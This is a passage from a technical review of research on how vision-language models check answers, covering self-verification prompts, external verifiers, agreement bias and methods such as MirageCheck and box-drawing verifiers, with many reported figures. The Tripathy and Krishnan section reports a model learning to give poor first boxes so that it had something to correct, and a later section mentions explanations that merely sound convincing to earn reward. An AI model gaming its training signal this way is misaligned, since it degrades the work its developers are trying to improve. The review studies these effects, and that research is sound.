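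A newer study, *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also found that the prompt's wording matters. Qwen2.5-VL-3B checked its own answers with each of eight prompts, and answered again whenever its verdict was "no". Final accuracy on general questions about photographs ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% depending on the prompt. One prompt was best on both photographs and science questions, but others did better on tables.

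Three of the prompts told the model to write its own check questions and answer them before giving a verdict. Asking for three questions instead of one lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 50.2% on the photographs and from 53.7% to 51.4% on tables. The model may have answered its own questions wrongly and then relied on those answers.

Zhu and colleagues compared the eight prompts with one another, not with unchecked answers, so this experiment doesn't show whether self-checks helped. In a separate experiment, having a different model, InternVL3, check the answers improved accuracy on all three datasets, and larger versions of InternVL3 generally helped more. *When to Rethink* is therefore better evidence for checks by another model than for self-checks.

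### Why some checks work better than others

LLaVA may have mentioned a clock on the wall in its description because the preceding words made one likely. It was first asked whether there was a clock during the check, when it had to answer without the rest of the description.

A medical self-check usually has no such advantage. If the original question was "Is there a fracture?", the model has already considered the fracture, and the verifier has to solve the same problem again, just as checking the answer "five" for the photograph of four people means counting them again.

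Region labelling falls in between. The generator had to choose one of 150 names, while the verifier only had to decide whether a given name fitted. Cropping also gave the verifier a view of the object that the generator hadn't had, which was possible because the question already specified the region. For a question like "How many people are there?", someone would first have to decide what to crop.

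A narrow question isn't enough by itself. Many medical questions have only two possible answers, yet Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong candidates and had the models answer again, the new answers to these two-option questions were correct only 13.9% of the time. Flipping a coin would have corrected about half of these errors. The models were consistently making the same mistake, and a narrower question can't fix that if the model misreads the image the same way each time.

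The wording of the check could also matter. "Is there a clock in the image?" doesn't imply that anyone has claimed there is one, whereas a medical verifier is told that it is looking at a "proposed answer", which might sway a verifier that tends to agree. Researchers could separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the question by checking each wrong answer twice, once as a neutral question and once as a proposal. They would need to include correct answers too, because a wording that makes the model say "no" more often would otherwise look like an improvement.

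## Checks on positions, counts and measurements

In the first version of *Verification Mirage*, the attention gap between generator and verifier was widest on spatial and quantitative questions. Jin and colleagues described verdicts on quantitative questions as the most reliable of the seven types, with error rates of about 30% to 40% and false acceptance rates of about 50% to 70%. Spatial questions ranked in the middle. If low attention to the image led to bad verdicts, these two types should have had the worst ones.

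### Verdicts by question type

The appendix of that version breaks the results down by question type and dataset. Only the best quantitative results have error rates of 30% to 40%. The average error rates are much higher, though still lower for quantitative questions than for spatial ones. The table weights every appendix entry equally.

| Question type | Wrong verdicts | Wrong candidates accepted |
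|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 49% | 71% |
| Spatial | 57% | 81% |

But the verifiers were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the question was quantitative. On four of the five datasets, balanced accuracy was nearly the same for quantitative questions as for the others. The exception was MedXpert-QA, which has only about 17 quantitative questions, so one verdict changes a model's error rate on them by about 6 points.

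An error rate can differ even when balanced accuracy doesn't, because it also depends on how strict the verifier is and how often the generator is right. Suppose that balanced accuracy is 55% for both types. With the false acceptance rates in the table, the verifier must then accept 81% of the correct quantitative answers and 91% of the correct spatial ones. If π is the share of candidates that are correct, the error rates require

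0.71(1 − π) + 0.19π = 0.49, so π ≈ 0.42 for quantitative questions, and

0.81(1 − π) + 0.09π = 0.57, so π ≈ 0.33 for spatial questions.

A generator that is right somewhat more often and a verifier that is slightly stricter would therefore produce the whole 8-point difference, even if the verifier got no more information from the image. In this example, more than half of the difference comes from the generator.

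Verifiers may be stricter about numbers because numerical answers are more specific. A candidate such as "3 cm" gives one value, which clearly contradicts any different value the verifier arrives at. "In the upper part of the lung" fits many images, so a verifier that tends to agree has little reason to reject it. Being stricter helps the verifier tell correct measurements from wrong ones only if its own value is usually right. Otherwise, it rejects correct measurements along with wrong ones.

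The attention gap wasn't strong evidence that the verdicts on quantitative questions would be especially bad. Longer prompts could have produced much of the gap, and Mann and colleagues found that the shape of a model's attention is a poor guide to its accuracy. The verdicts also weren't especially good, so their quality is less puzzling than it first seems.

In the revised version, Jin and colleagues no longer rank the question types. They plotted false acceptance for all 210 combinations of seven types, six models and five datasets, and the types overlapped so much that none was reliably good or bad. For every type, the main problem was that verifiers accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones.

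Labeling errors may explain some of this overlap. Three language models sorted the questions by type, and at least two of them agreed on 97.5% of the questions from SLAKE but only 81.6% of those from PathVQA. If some spatial questions were labeled as anatomy and some anatomical ones as spatial reasoning, the types would look more alike than they are. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that positions and quantities are as easy to check as anything else.

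### When the verifier already has the measurement

In their test with coordinates, Jin and colleagues asked a very simple spatial question: on which side of the image's midpoint does the centre of a marked structure lie? Five verifiers judged candidate answers for 40 medical images, with and without one of the structure's coordinates. Half of the answers were correct, and each condition had 400 cases.

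| Extra information | Correct verdicts, out of all attempts | Accuracy of clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 54.8% |
| Coordinate on the other axis | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| Coordinate on the axis in question | 57.3% | 60.4% |

The last column leaves out replies without a usable verdict. Without help, the verifiers performed close to chance on a very simple spatial question. Giving them the useful coordinate raised the share of correct verdicts by 9 percentage points.

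About four in ten of the clear verdicts were wrong, even though the coordinate given in the text was enough to decide every case. For example, a centre at 30% of the image's width is left of the midpoint, and a model can work that out without the image. So neither poor vision nor low attention to the image can explain these errors.

Two conventions may have caused some of the difficulty. Vertical image coordinates usually count down from the top, so a large value means a low position. In radiology, "left" usually means the patient's left, which is often on the right side of the picture. Jin and colleagues don't separate the vertical and horizontal axes, so it isn't clear how much either convention mattered. Whatever the reason, these small models had difficulty reaching a verdict from a known position, and better perception alone wouldn't fix that.

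### A model that looks at its own box

In an ordinary self-check, the verifier gets the same image tokens the generator had. For questions about position, a program can instead give the verifier a new image with the answer drawn on it. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) tested whether a model can correct its answer when given this marked image.

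The experiment used Qwen3-VL-4B and 505 test images. The model received a photograph with a description, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left", and had to give the coordinates of a box around the thing described. A program then drew this box on the photograph in transparent red and added the new picture to the context, with an instruction to examine the red box, find errors in its position and give a corrected box. The model did this check twice, so it produced three boxes in all.

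To score a box, Tripathy and Krishnan compared it with the true one by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers.

Their main measure counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. For a person 200 pixels wide, a box of the right size that is 50 pixels too far to the left has an IoU of 150/250, or 0.6, and counts as correct. If the box is 100 pixels too far to the left, its IoU is 100/300, or 0.33, and it counts as wrong.

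With a single attempt and no loop, the model was right 79.6% of the time. When Tripathy and Krishnan put the untrained model through the loop, its last box was right only 17.0% of the time. Much of this drop seems to have come before the model received any drawing, although they attribute it to feeding a model its own drawn box. Even the best of the three boxes was right only 48.7% of the time, so the first box can't have been right more often than that. The prompt for the loop, which also asked for written reasoning, had apparently already lowered accuracy by more than 30 points.

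### Training the model to correct its box

Tripathy and Krishnan then trained the model for the task in two stages. In the first, supervised stage, they took the model's own imperfect boxes and moved them step by step towards the true one, while a stronger model wrote a reason for each correction. They had first tried starting from randomly shifted copies of the true box, but this taught the model to give poor first boxes, like those in its examples, which left it something to correct. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for the IoU of its last box.

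After training, the best of the three boxes was right 82.0% of the time, 2.4 points more than a single attempt by the original model. An earlier version of the paper reported this as an improvement, but choosing the best box requires knowing the true box, which users of the model don't. In the new version, Tripathy and Krishnan compare rules that don't require the true box.

One rule is to stop when the box hardly moves, while others use the model's confidence. To measure this confidence, the researchers drew each box on the image, asked the model whether the red box was correct, and recorded the probability of "yes".

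| Box used as the answer | Supervised training only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Box at which movement falls below 5% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| First box with at least 50% confidence | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| Box with the highest confidence | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best box, chosen with the answer key | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Every usable rule did worse than keeping the first box. The 2.4-point gain from the answer key comes to about 12 of the 505 images, so even a perfect verifier could have gained little here, and mistakes could have lost much more. On the easiest two thirds of the images, where the first box had an IoU of at least 0.75, a later step made the box worse in 63% of cases after supervised training. Reinforcement learning cut this to 8%, mostly by teaching the model not to change its box.

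The training data may have created part of the problem. Tripathy and Krishnan left out examples in which the model's box already had an IoU above 0.85, because there was little left to correct. So the model was trained to move red boxes but never to approve one. It could well "correct" a good box even if it could recognise it as good.

### How much the model's confidence was worth

The correlation between the model's confidence in a box and the box's IoU was about 0.22, so in a linear model, confidence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in IoU. Average confidence was about 40%, although most boxes were correct.

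This is the reverse of agreement bias, since the model rejected most of its own boxes. It may have learned in training that a red box is usually wrong. Tripathy and Krishnan tested only the trained versions, so the result doesn't show how the original model would judge its boxes. They also used only one wording for the question.

The confidence did carry some information. After supervised training, the most confident box was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the last box, and no rule based on movement did as well. But choosing by confidence didn't improve on a first answer that was already strong. After both stages of training, the most confident box was the best one for 84.6% of images, while the first box was the best for 90%.

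A rule that kept the first box unless a later one had clearly higher confidence might have done better, but none of the rules worked that way. The rule with the 50% threshold made the model continue whenever its confidence was below 50%, which was often the case for good boxes. Raising the threshold to 90% lowered accuracy further, to 66.7% and 74.7%.

### Drawing the true box or a mirrored one

Tripathy and Krishnan also tested whether the model uses the drawn box at all. They left the model's first answer unchanged in the context and drew one of three red boxes on the image. This was either the model's own box, the true box, or the true box mirrored through the centre of the image, which put it in the wrong place for most objects. The model then gave one new box.

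| Red box in the picture | IoU of new box with true box | IoU of new box with red box |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| True box | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| Mirrored box | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.09 / 0.08 |

The first number in each cell is for the model with supervised training only, and the second is for the model with both stages. Drawing the true box on the picture barely helped. When the model's first box was wrong, it gave a correct new box in 14% to 18% of cases with the true box drawn, compared with 11% to 13% with its own wrong box drawn.

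Tripathy and Krishnan conclude that the model responds to the presence of a red box rather than its position, and that it doesn't read the drawing. The mirrored box contradicts the stronger form of this claim. It differs from the model's own red box only in position and size, yet it lowered the IoU by 0.06 to 0.08, so the drawing did influence the answer.

The red box was also an odd hint, because the instruction presented it as the model's own earlier answer and asked for corrections, without saying that it might be the true box. A model that followed the instruction would move away from the true box. The context still contained the coordinates of the first box as text, so the model could adjust those numbers without reading the picture. The high overlap between its new box and its earlier one suggests that it often did something close to that.

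Tripathy and Krishnan also kept all three attempts within a single turn of the model's own text, where Shi and colleagues' models did badly after an image swap. It would be fairer to test whether a model can check a position by showing it a drawn box in a fresh context and asking neutrally whether the box fits the description. The confidence test comes closest to this, but it used models that had learned in training to move red boxes.

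### A verifier for another model's positions

In *GuideGround*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) improved results by checking positions, under quite different conditions. Their task was to find an object in a 3D scan of a room from a description such as "the chair to the far left hand side of the taller desk". "Left" depends on where the observer stands, which the description often leaves out.

A specialised 3D model, not a general vision-language model, first looked for the object from four viewpoints a quarter turn apart. If all four predictions agreed, or if one object's combined score was much higher than the others, the system accepted the prediction without a check. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 Luna verified it, using the description, an overhead view of the room for each viewpoint with numbered boxes around objects, a text description of each object, and the 3D model's predictions. It was instructed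 to treat those predictions as strong evidence and to override them only when the spatial evidence clearly contradicted them.

The checks raised accuracy from 65.18% to 68.05%. Wang and colleagues report how many wrong answers the verifier corrected, but not how many right answers it made wrong. The last column of the table gives that second number, derived from the change in accuracy.

| Description | Cases | Checked | Corrected | Spoiled |
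|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the viewpoint | 2,478 | 727 | 75 | about 25 |
| Doesn't depend on it | 5,006 | 1,322 | 200 | about 35 |
| All | 7,484 | 2,049 | 275 | about 60 |

The verifier corrected between four and five wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. It did worst on descriptions that depend on the viewpoint, where Wang and colleagues most wanted it to help. It corrected only three of those answers for each one it made wrong, compared with nearly six for other descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute 189 of the 275 corrections to spatial reasoning rather than better object recognition. But the verifier itself classified the corrections, so that split rests only on its own explanations for changing answers.

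GPT-5.6 Luna was less accurate than the model it was checking, which was right 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues had Luna find the objects by itself, it was right 54.6% of the time with images and 28.6% without them. It could still improve on the other model's answers because the two made different mistakes. A model checking its own answers lacks this advantage, which is a reason not to treat the result as evidence for self-verification.

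The 26-point difference between working with and without images shows that GPT-5.6 Luna relies heavily on images when it looks for an object. It probably also used them when it acted as the verifier, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the verifier without images, and it also had the object descriptions and the 3D model's scores.

Selective checking probably contributed as well. The system left 73% of the answers alone, and its prompt favoured keeping the rest. Tripathy and Krishnan's loop revised every box, including the two thirds that were already good, under an instruction to make corrections. When the first answer is strong, a position check can help only if it favours keeping that answer.

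### One true/false question for each option

In *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, Hu and Liu replaced a multiple-choice question with a true/false question about each option. If the model accepts exactly one option, that becomes the answer. If it accepts several, it chooses among those, and if it accepts none, it chooses among all of them. They tested this mainly with GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024.

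In one task, the model has to identify from a map of named places whether one place is northwest, southwest, southeast or northeast of another. GPT-4o chose the right direction 78.3% of the time. When it judged a separate claim for each direction, such as "A is northwest of B", accuracy rose to 84.5%. Asking the original question five times and taking the most frequent answer gave only 78.7%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

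This is perhaps the best evidence that a model can check a position more easily than it can state one. Only the form of the question changed, while the map and the four options stayed the same. The place names presumably don't reveal the locations, so a model without the map would guess right about 25% of the time. An accuracy of 84.5% therefore means the verdicts depended on the image. CogVLM, an older open-weight model, gained about as many points, but only from 25.5% to 31.3%, so its verdicts were still not much better than guesses.

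In two other tasks, Hu and Liu also drew grid lines on the image before adding the checks.

| Task for GPT-4o | Original image | With grid lines | With grid lines and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a given cell | 47.2% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Find the path through a maze | 16.5% | 68.7% | 75.7% |

The lines helped far more than the checks did. GPT-4o could apparently recognise the objects well enough but had trouble working out which one was in the third row and third column. Once lines marked the cells, the checks had little left to correct.

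The maze had too many possible paths to ask about each one separately, so the model instead had to state whether each cell on its path was blue, which meant open. Accuracy rose by 7 points even though this was an in-line self-check, with the path and the checks in the same reply. Each check covered only the colour of one marked cell, which is much easier to judge than whether the whole path is right. The gain may also have come from planning, because a model told to confirm every cell might choose its path more carefully.

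### Many boxes that match the same description

Hu and Liu also tried their method on the task of finding a described object in a photograph. GPT-4o got 8.4% right on the RefCOCO validation set when it wrote the box coordinates itself, so they used a separate object detector to propose about five boxes per image and had GPT-4o pick one. It was right 62.1% of the time when it chose among all the boxes at once, and 71.7% of the time when it first answered a true/false question about each. GPT-5 reached 79.3% with the same method.

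These results also show agreement bias. Only one object per image fits the description, but GPT-4o accepted more than one box in 45.5% of the images.

| Boxes accepted | Share of images | Average boxes before and after | Accuracy | Accuracy when choosing among all boxes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 41.0% | 3.6 → 1 | 80.8% | 72.4% |
| More than one | 45.5% | 7.0 → 4.2 | 71.7% | 58.2% |
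| None | 11.0% | 3.5 → 3.5 | 54.8% | 54.8% |

In the remaining 2.5% of images, the detector hadn't proposed a usable box. If each of the other images has exactly one correct box, and GPT-4o usually accepted that box, then it also accepted somewhat under 40% of the wrong ones. The true rate may be lower, because detectors sometimes draw two boxes around the same object and both could be correct.

Even so, the verdicts were useful. About two thirds of the overall gain came from images where GPT-4o accepted several boxes. It couldn't find the right one with true/false questions alone, but it could rule out nearly three of the seven, which made the final choice easier. A verifier with a high false acceptance rate can still help when there are verdicts on several candidates to compare. When a model checks only one candidate, there are no other verdicts to compare, so every false acceptance becomes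 a final answer.

Part of the gain may come from less cluttered pictures rather than from checking. GPT-4o needed a picture with every box drawn on it to choose among them all at once, while each true/false question showed only one box. Hu and Liu mention the clutter. A fairer comparison would also show the boxes one at a time when the model has to choose between them.

Hu and Liu make the verifier stricter by telling it to answer "false" whenever it is uncertain. They tested this on a jigsaw task, where the model had to decide which of two tiles, if either, completed a picture. Ordinary true/false questions raised accuracy from 51.6% to 52.8%, and the stricter instruction raised it to 56.8%. The task has only 150 questions, which Hu and Liu ran eight times each. Their confidence intervals, about 1 to 2 points either way, seem to reflect variation between runs but not the larger uncertainty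 about how the method would do on a new set of 150 questions.

GPT-4o checked its own answers only in the maze task. In the other tasks, the candidates came from a detector or a fixed list, so most of them were not errors that GPT-4o itself found convincing. The gains therefore probably overstate how much self-verification would help.

### Counts that contradict what the model expects

Unlike a box or a compass direction, a count doesn't show the verifier what to look at, and the model may also have a strong expectation about the number. *Vision Language Models are Biased* tested models on familiar images altered to make this expectation wrong, such as a three-stripe logo with a fourth stripe added. Models that couldn't count the stripes did about as poorly on yes/no questions about what the picture showed, so asking them to confirm or reject an answer didn't make the extra stripe easier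 to notice.

A yes/no question about a logo's identity isn't quite a check of a count, because someone might recognise the brand, notice the extra stripe and still answer "yes". But the result suggests that the expectation affects verdicts as well as answers. If a model answers "three" because the logo normally has three stripes, the same knowledge makes "three" look right when it checks its own answer.

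Masking the background of such images improved the models' answers, so the background seems to have helped lead them to the familiar number. The baseball glove in Lan and colleagues' experiment is a similar case. As the altered Audi logo showed, a model can attend to the right objects and still make this kind of error.

Altered images can also show why a verifier fails, which ordinary images often can't. Suppose three verifiers judge the candidate answers "three" and "four" for the logo with four stripes.

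| Verifier | "Three" (wrong) | "Four" (correct) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | Accepts | Accepts | 50% |
| Relies on the familiar logo | Accepts | Rejects | 0% |
| Counts correctly | Rejects | Accepts | 100% |

On the original logo with three stripes, the verifier that relies on the familiar logo would score 100%, just like the one that counts. On the altered logo, it falls below chance, while a verifier that agrees with everything stays at 50%. An experimenter who offers only the wrong candidate for the altered logo can't tell these last two verifiers apart, because both accept it. The test must therefore include both candidates and both versions of the image.

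Hu and Liu's results suggest that having the generator give a location for each thing it counted could make a count easier to check. For the photograph of four people and a coat on a chair, the answer "five" would come with five boxes. The verifier could then judge each box separately, including whether the box around the coat contains a person. It might still get this wrong, as GPT-4o did with many of the wrong boxes it received, but it would be judging one marked object rather than a number it is already biased toward.

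Boxes would expose things the generator counted by mistake, but not things it missed. If the generator boxed four people and missed a fifth half-hidden in a doorway, every box would pass but the count would still be wrong. The verifier would also have to search the rest of the picture for people without a box, with no help from the candidate answer.

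## Experiments that try to ground the check

If verifiers accept wrong answers because they look at the image too little, making them look at it more should improve their verdicts. Researchers have tried strengthening the image's influence inside the network and changing what the verifier has to write before it judges. The results show which repairs help and provide evidence about what goes wrong in an ordinary check.

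A repair has to raise balanced accuracy, since a verifier can lower its false acceptance rate just by rejecting more answers of every kind.

### Strengthening the visual signal

In *CausalLens*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that visual signals are strong in a model's early layers and then fade quickly. Their method adjusts the vectors that pass between layers so that the image keeps more influence on the answer. It needs no training or second pass. *ClearSight* (2025) presents another way to strengthen the visual signal. Both methods aim to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the picture, so using them on verifiers is a new application.

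Jin and colleagues applied both to their six medical verifiers. The table shows the main results averaged over all models and datasets. The false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72.9% | 16% | 55.5% |
| With CausalLens | 64.0% | 26% | 55.0% |
| With ClearSight | 63.2% | 27% | 54.9% |

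Each method lowered false acceptance by 9 or 10 points and raised false rejection by about as much, so the verifiers had mostly become stricter. If 41.2% of the candidates are correct, as in the earlier calculation, an accepted answer is correct about 45% of the time in all three rows.

The averages hide large differences between models. CausalLens cut Phi-4's false acceptance rate from 46% to 30%, but Phi-4 then rejected 59% of its correct answers. The same method left Gemma-4 almost unchanged. ClearSight made Qwen3-VL more lenient, raising its false acceptance rate from 56% to 68%. The only gain in balanced accuracy above one point was for Qwen3-VL with CausalLens, from 56.9% to 58.4%. (The per-model figures put ClearSight's average false acceptance rate at 69.9% rather than 63.2%, so its effect on strictness is uncertain. Its balanced accuracy is between 54% and 55% either way.)

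These results count against the lazy-verifier hypothesis only to the extent that the methods made the verifiers use the relevant part of the image. A general boost to the image signal also strengthens whatever the model misreads. If the model mistakes the coat on the chair for a fifth person, a stronger signal from the coat won't correct the mistake.

Boosting attention to the image can help when a model can read the picture but relies on text instead. In the VisualSwap experiment, doubling the attention weights on the image raised accuracy by 18 points for one model that could read the new picture well when it had no earlier reasoning to follow. The medical verifiers seem to have a different problem.

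### Hiding the candidate

Hiding the proposed answer and having the model answer again corrected only 8.3% of wrong candidates, as described earlier, although it should fix many errors if the proposed answer sways the verifier. Jin and colleagues' main results show that the new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of known-wrong cases. Their appendix gives 75.7%, which is probably lower because it leaves out new answers that a fresh judge rated as correct.

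A verifier that always answered the question itself and accepted any candidate compatible with its answer would accept 76% to 79% of the wrong candidates. The ordinary verifiers accepted about 73%, so skipping the work of answering seems to explain little of their false acceptance, though the two rates come from different samples.

Such a verifier could still be better overall if it accepted more of the correct candidates. Jin and colleagues tried something similar on PMC-VQA, withdrawing an acceptance whenever the model's second answer disagreed with the candidate. False acceptance fell from 72.5% to 64.9%, and false rejection rose from 14.8% to 18.7%. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% to 58.2%, so disagreement between the two answers carries some information about errors.

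The gain may have been small because the model was unlikely to give conflicting answers. Jin and colleagues used the original prompt at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from word choice.

### Writing down what success looks like

Andrade and colleagues developed Self-Grounded Verification for judging AI agents. The model first receives only the task and the first screenshot of the run, and describes what a good attempt should involve. It then receives the full run and its own description, reasons about both and gives a verdict.

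If the task is to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a cart, the first step might produce "sort by price, then check that the case isn't transparent". The verifier then has something specific to look for in the run. Andrade and colleagues think models already contain knowledge of what good behaviour looks like but fail to use it once they are shown a finished attempt.

| Verifier | Failed runs accepted, before → after | Successful runs rejected, before → after |
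|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% → 22% | 10% → 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not thinking | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 47% → 29% | 8% → 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% → 46% | 8% → 11% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 35% | 4% → 8% |

Unlike the visual boosts, this method helped the models separate good attempts from bad ones. Balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 10.5 points across all 14 model configurations. Some of the added rejections were reasonable, because the benchmark's scripts sometimes count a lucky result as a success.

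The method's first step produces expectations about behaviour rather than a description of the screenshots, and its second step uses the same screenshots as before. Despite the method's name, neither step prompts the verifier to look more closely at the images. The verifiers had apparently lacked a standard to judge against. This explanation is consistent with the findings that expectations written by weaker models also helped stronger ones, and that the method did better than evaluation criteria people had written for the tasks.

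Andrade and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to the models' limited ability to combine visual perception with language. A list of expected steps can't fix that limitation, which may be why the method helped less on medical images. Jin and colleagues report that it raised average balanced accuracy on those images by about 2 points, to 57.8%. Qwen3-VL, Lingshu and MedGemma gained 4 to 5 points, but Phi-4 became more lenient and its balanced accuracy fell.

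### Describing the images before judging

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, had a judge begin with the images. The judge compares two responses to the same prompt, and both the prompt and the responses can contain pictures. It has to work through a fixed chain:

1. Describe what each image shows.
2. List the claims that each response makes.
3. Check each claim against the descriptions.
4. Evaluate both responses against criteria for the task.
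5. Give each response a score.

Kumar and colleagues chose this order because of the finding that attention to the image fades as a model writes. They want the judge to record early on what the image shows, then refer back to that record.

They first tested the chain as a prompt, without training, on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on comparisons of edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 comparisons, so the gains are 19 and about 8 more correct choices, and the second gain could easily be due to chance.

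After training, the judge reached 77.0% on the full benchmark, up from 58.5% for the original model. But the training also rewarded correct choices and choices that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. Before Kumar and colleagues added the reward for consistency, the model picked the first response about twice as often as the second. They don't report a judge trained in the same way without the chain, so we can't attribute the 18.5-point gain to describing the images.

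Kumar and colleagues also gave the untrained model blank or shuffled images, and its accuracy fell close to chance. This shows that its choices depended on the images, which is expected when the task is to compare image edits. They ran this test only with the chain, not with the ordinary prompt, so it doesn't show whether the chain made the model rely on the images more.

The judge also has both responses in its prompt when it writes its descriptions. If a response mentions five people, the judge may describe five people and then find that the claim matches its description.

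### Testing one visual difference

Jin and colleagues introduced MirageCheck in the revised paper. It avoids this problem by hiding the answers while the model observes the image, and it runs only on candidates the verifier has already accepted.

Suppose the verifier has accepted "five" for the photograph of four people and a coat on a chair. The same model first answers the question again in a fresh context without the candidate, and this time answers "four". MirageCheck uses the disagreement to decide what to check, rather than counting the second answer as a vote, in three steps called Contrast, Measure and Bind. The wording in the last column is invented.

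| Step | What the model receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | "Five" and "four", but no image | "List every person in the picture and where each one is." |
| Measure | The image and this instruction, but neither answer | "Two people sit on the left and two on the right. A coat hangs on an empty chair." |
| Bind | This description and the two answers in random order, without being told which was the candidate | "The description supports 'four'." |

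Since the candidate was "five", MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance. But if the model mistakes the coat for a person again during Measure, Bind will choose "five" and the wrong answer will remain accepted. And if the model's second answer is also "five", MirageCheck has no disagreement to build a test from.

Counts are hard for this method. Contrast doesn't use the image, and the answers "four" and "five" don't show where the disputed person is, so the result can be little more than a more careful request for the same count. The answers "left lung" and "right lung", however, already show what the model should look for.

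On average, MirageCheck separated correct and wrong answers better than Self-Grounded Verification did. The false rejection rates again follow from the other two columns.

| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 72.9% | 16% | 55.5% |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 58.89% | 26% | 57.78% |
| MirageCheck | 39.51% | 38% | 61.24% |

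MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers than the ordinary check, but it rejected more than a third of the correct ones. With 41.2% of candidate answers correct, an answer it accepted would be right about 52% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary check. MirageCheck averaged about nine model calls per question on two of the datasets.

The table shows a 19-point drop in false acceptance compared with Self-Grounded Verification, but Jin and colleagues' abstract gives 14.6 points. The smaller figure matches the average of their per-model results, which also show a smaller gain in balanced accuracy, 2.6 points instead of 3.5.

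On MedXpert-QA, a test of expert medical reasoning, five of the six models had lower balanced accuracy with MirageCheck than with Self-Grounded Verification. Their false acceptance rates fell there too, so MirageCheck was rejecting too many correct answers. Two diagnoses may differ in ways that a model of this size can't see in the image, or that depend on knowledge it doesn't have.

### What makes MirageCheck work

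Jin and colleagues tested whether hiding the answers matters by rerunning 361 cases from PathVQA. When the model could read both answers during Measure, false acceptance rose from 52.8% to 55.8%. Revealing which answer was the candidate during Bind raised false acceptance by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. Hiding the answers during Measure therefore seems to help, but it explains only a small part of MirageCheck's effect.

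They also compared MirageCheck with two simpler ways of withdrawing acceptances on PMC-VQA.

| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Withdraw acceptances at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Withdraw when a second answer disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

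Jin and colleagues describe the random control as withdrawing as many acceptances as MirageCheck, but judging by the acceptance rates, it withdrew far fewer. Random withdrawal lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points and of correct answers by 8, while MirageCheck lowered them by 32 and 17. A control that withdrew as many acceptances as MirageCheck would have had a balanced accuracy of about 54%, so they are still right that rejecting more answers can't by itself explain MirageCheck's gain.

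The comparison with the second-answer control is harder to interpret. The control withdrew every acceptance where the two answers disagreed, yet MirageCheck withdrew far more, so it must have tested many candidates that the control kept, perhaps because it used a different prompt to obtain the rival answers. Its 6-point lead could therefore come partly from finding more disagreements, not only from testing them against the image.

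The extra model calls don't seem to explain the gain either. On two datasets, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. But the nine checks ran at temperature zero, so their results were probably nearly identical. Nine checks with different wording would have been a stronger baseline.

### Verifiers that must point to the error

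In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to show where an error is. Each verifier receives an image and a prompt and decides whether the image fits the prompt. If it doesn't, the verifier has to draw a box around the part that is wrong. Training rewards the overlap between this box and the correct one, measured by IoU.

The researchers compared this with training verifiers to explain the error in words. Another language model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. The table gives accuracy on ViVerBench, a benchmark for this kind of verdict.

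| Starting model | Before training | Trained with boxes | Trained with written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 65.0% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 67.0% |

The abstract says that boxes outperform written explanations, but verdicts were equally accurate with either. The advantage of boxes is in training. A simple formula can score them about a thousand times faster than a language model can score an explanation, and each training step took about a fifth less time with boxes. Using boxes also prevents a verifier from earning the reward with an explanation that merely sounds convincing.

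When Zhang and colleagues trained the verdicts and the boxes as separate tasks, overall accuracy rose to 66.8% and 68.0%, with much larger gains on counting and spatial relations.

| Type of question | OmniVerifier-7B, before → after | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 52.7% → 71.0% | 48.9% → 56.5% |
| Spatial relations | 80.8% → 84.6% | 64.2% → 71.7% |
| Mazes | 49.0% → 44.1% | 42.0% → 38.0% |

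Before training, both models performed at about chance on counting. Learning to locate errors may have helped because a verifier that can mark each object separately can check a count. Accuracy fell on mazes, which require following a path.

The comparison has no version trained for equally long on verdicts alone, so the extra training could explain part of the gain. The verifiers also judged images rather than their own answers. Still, this is the most encouraging result for checks on counts, and it came from training the model in a visual skill the check requires.

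### Comparing visual claims with extracted facts

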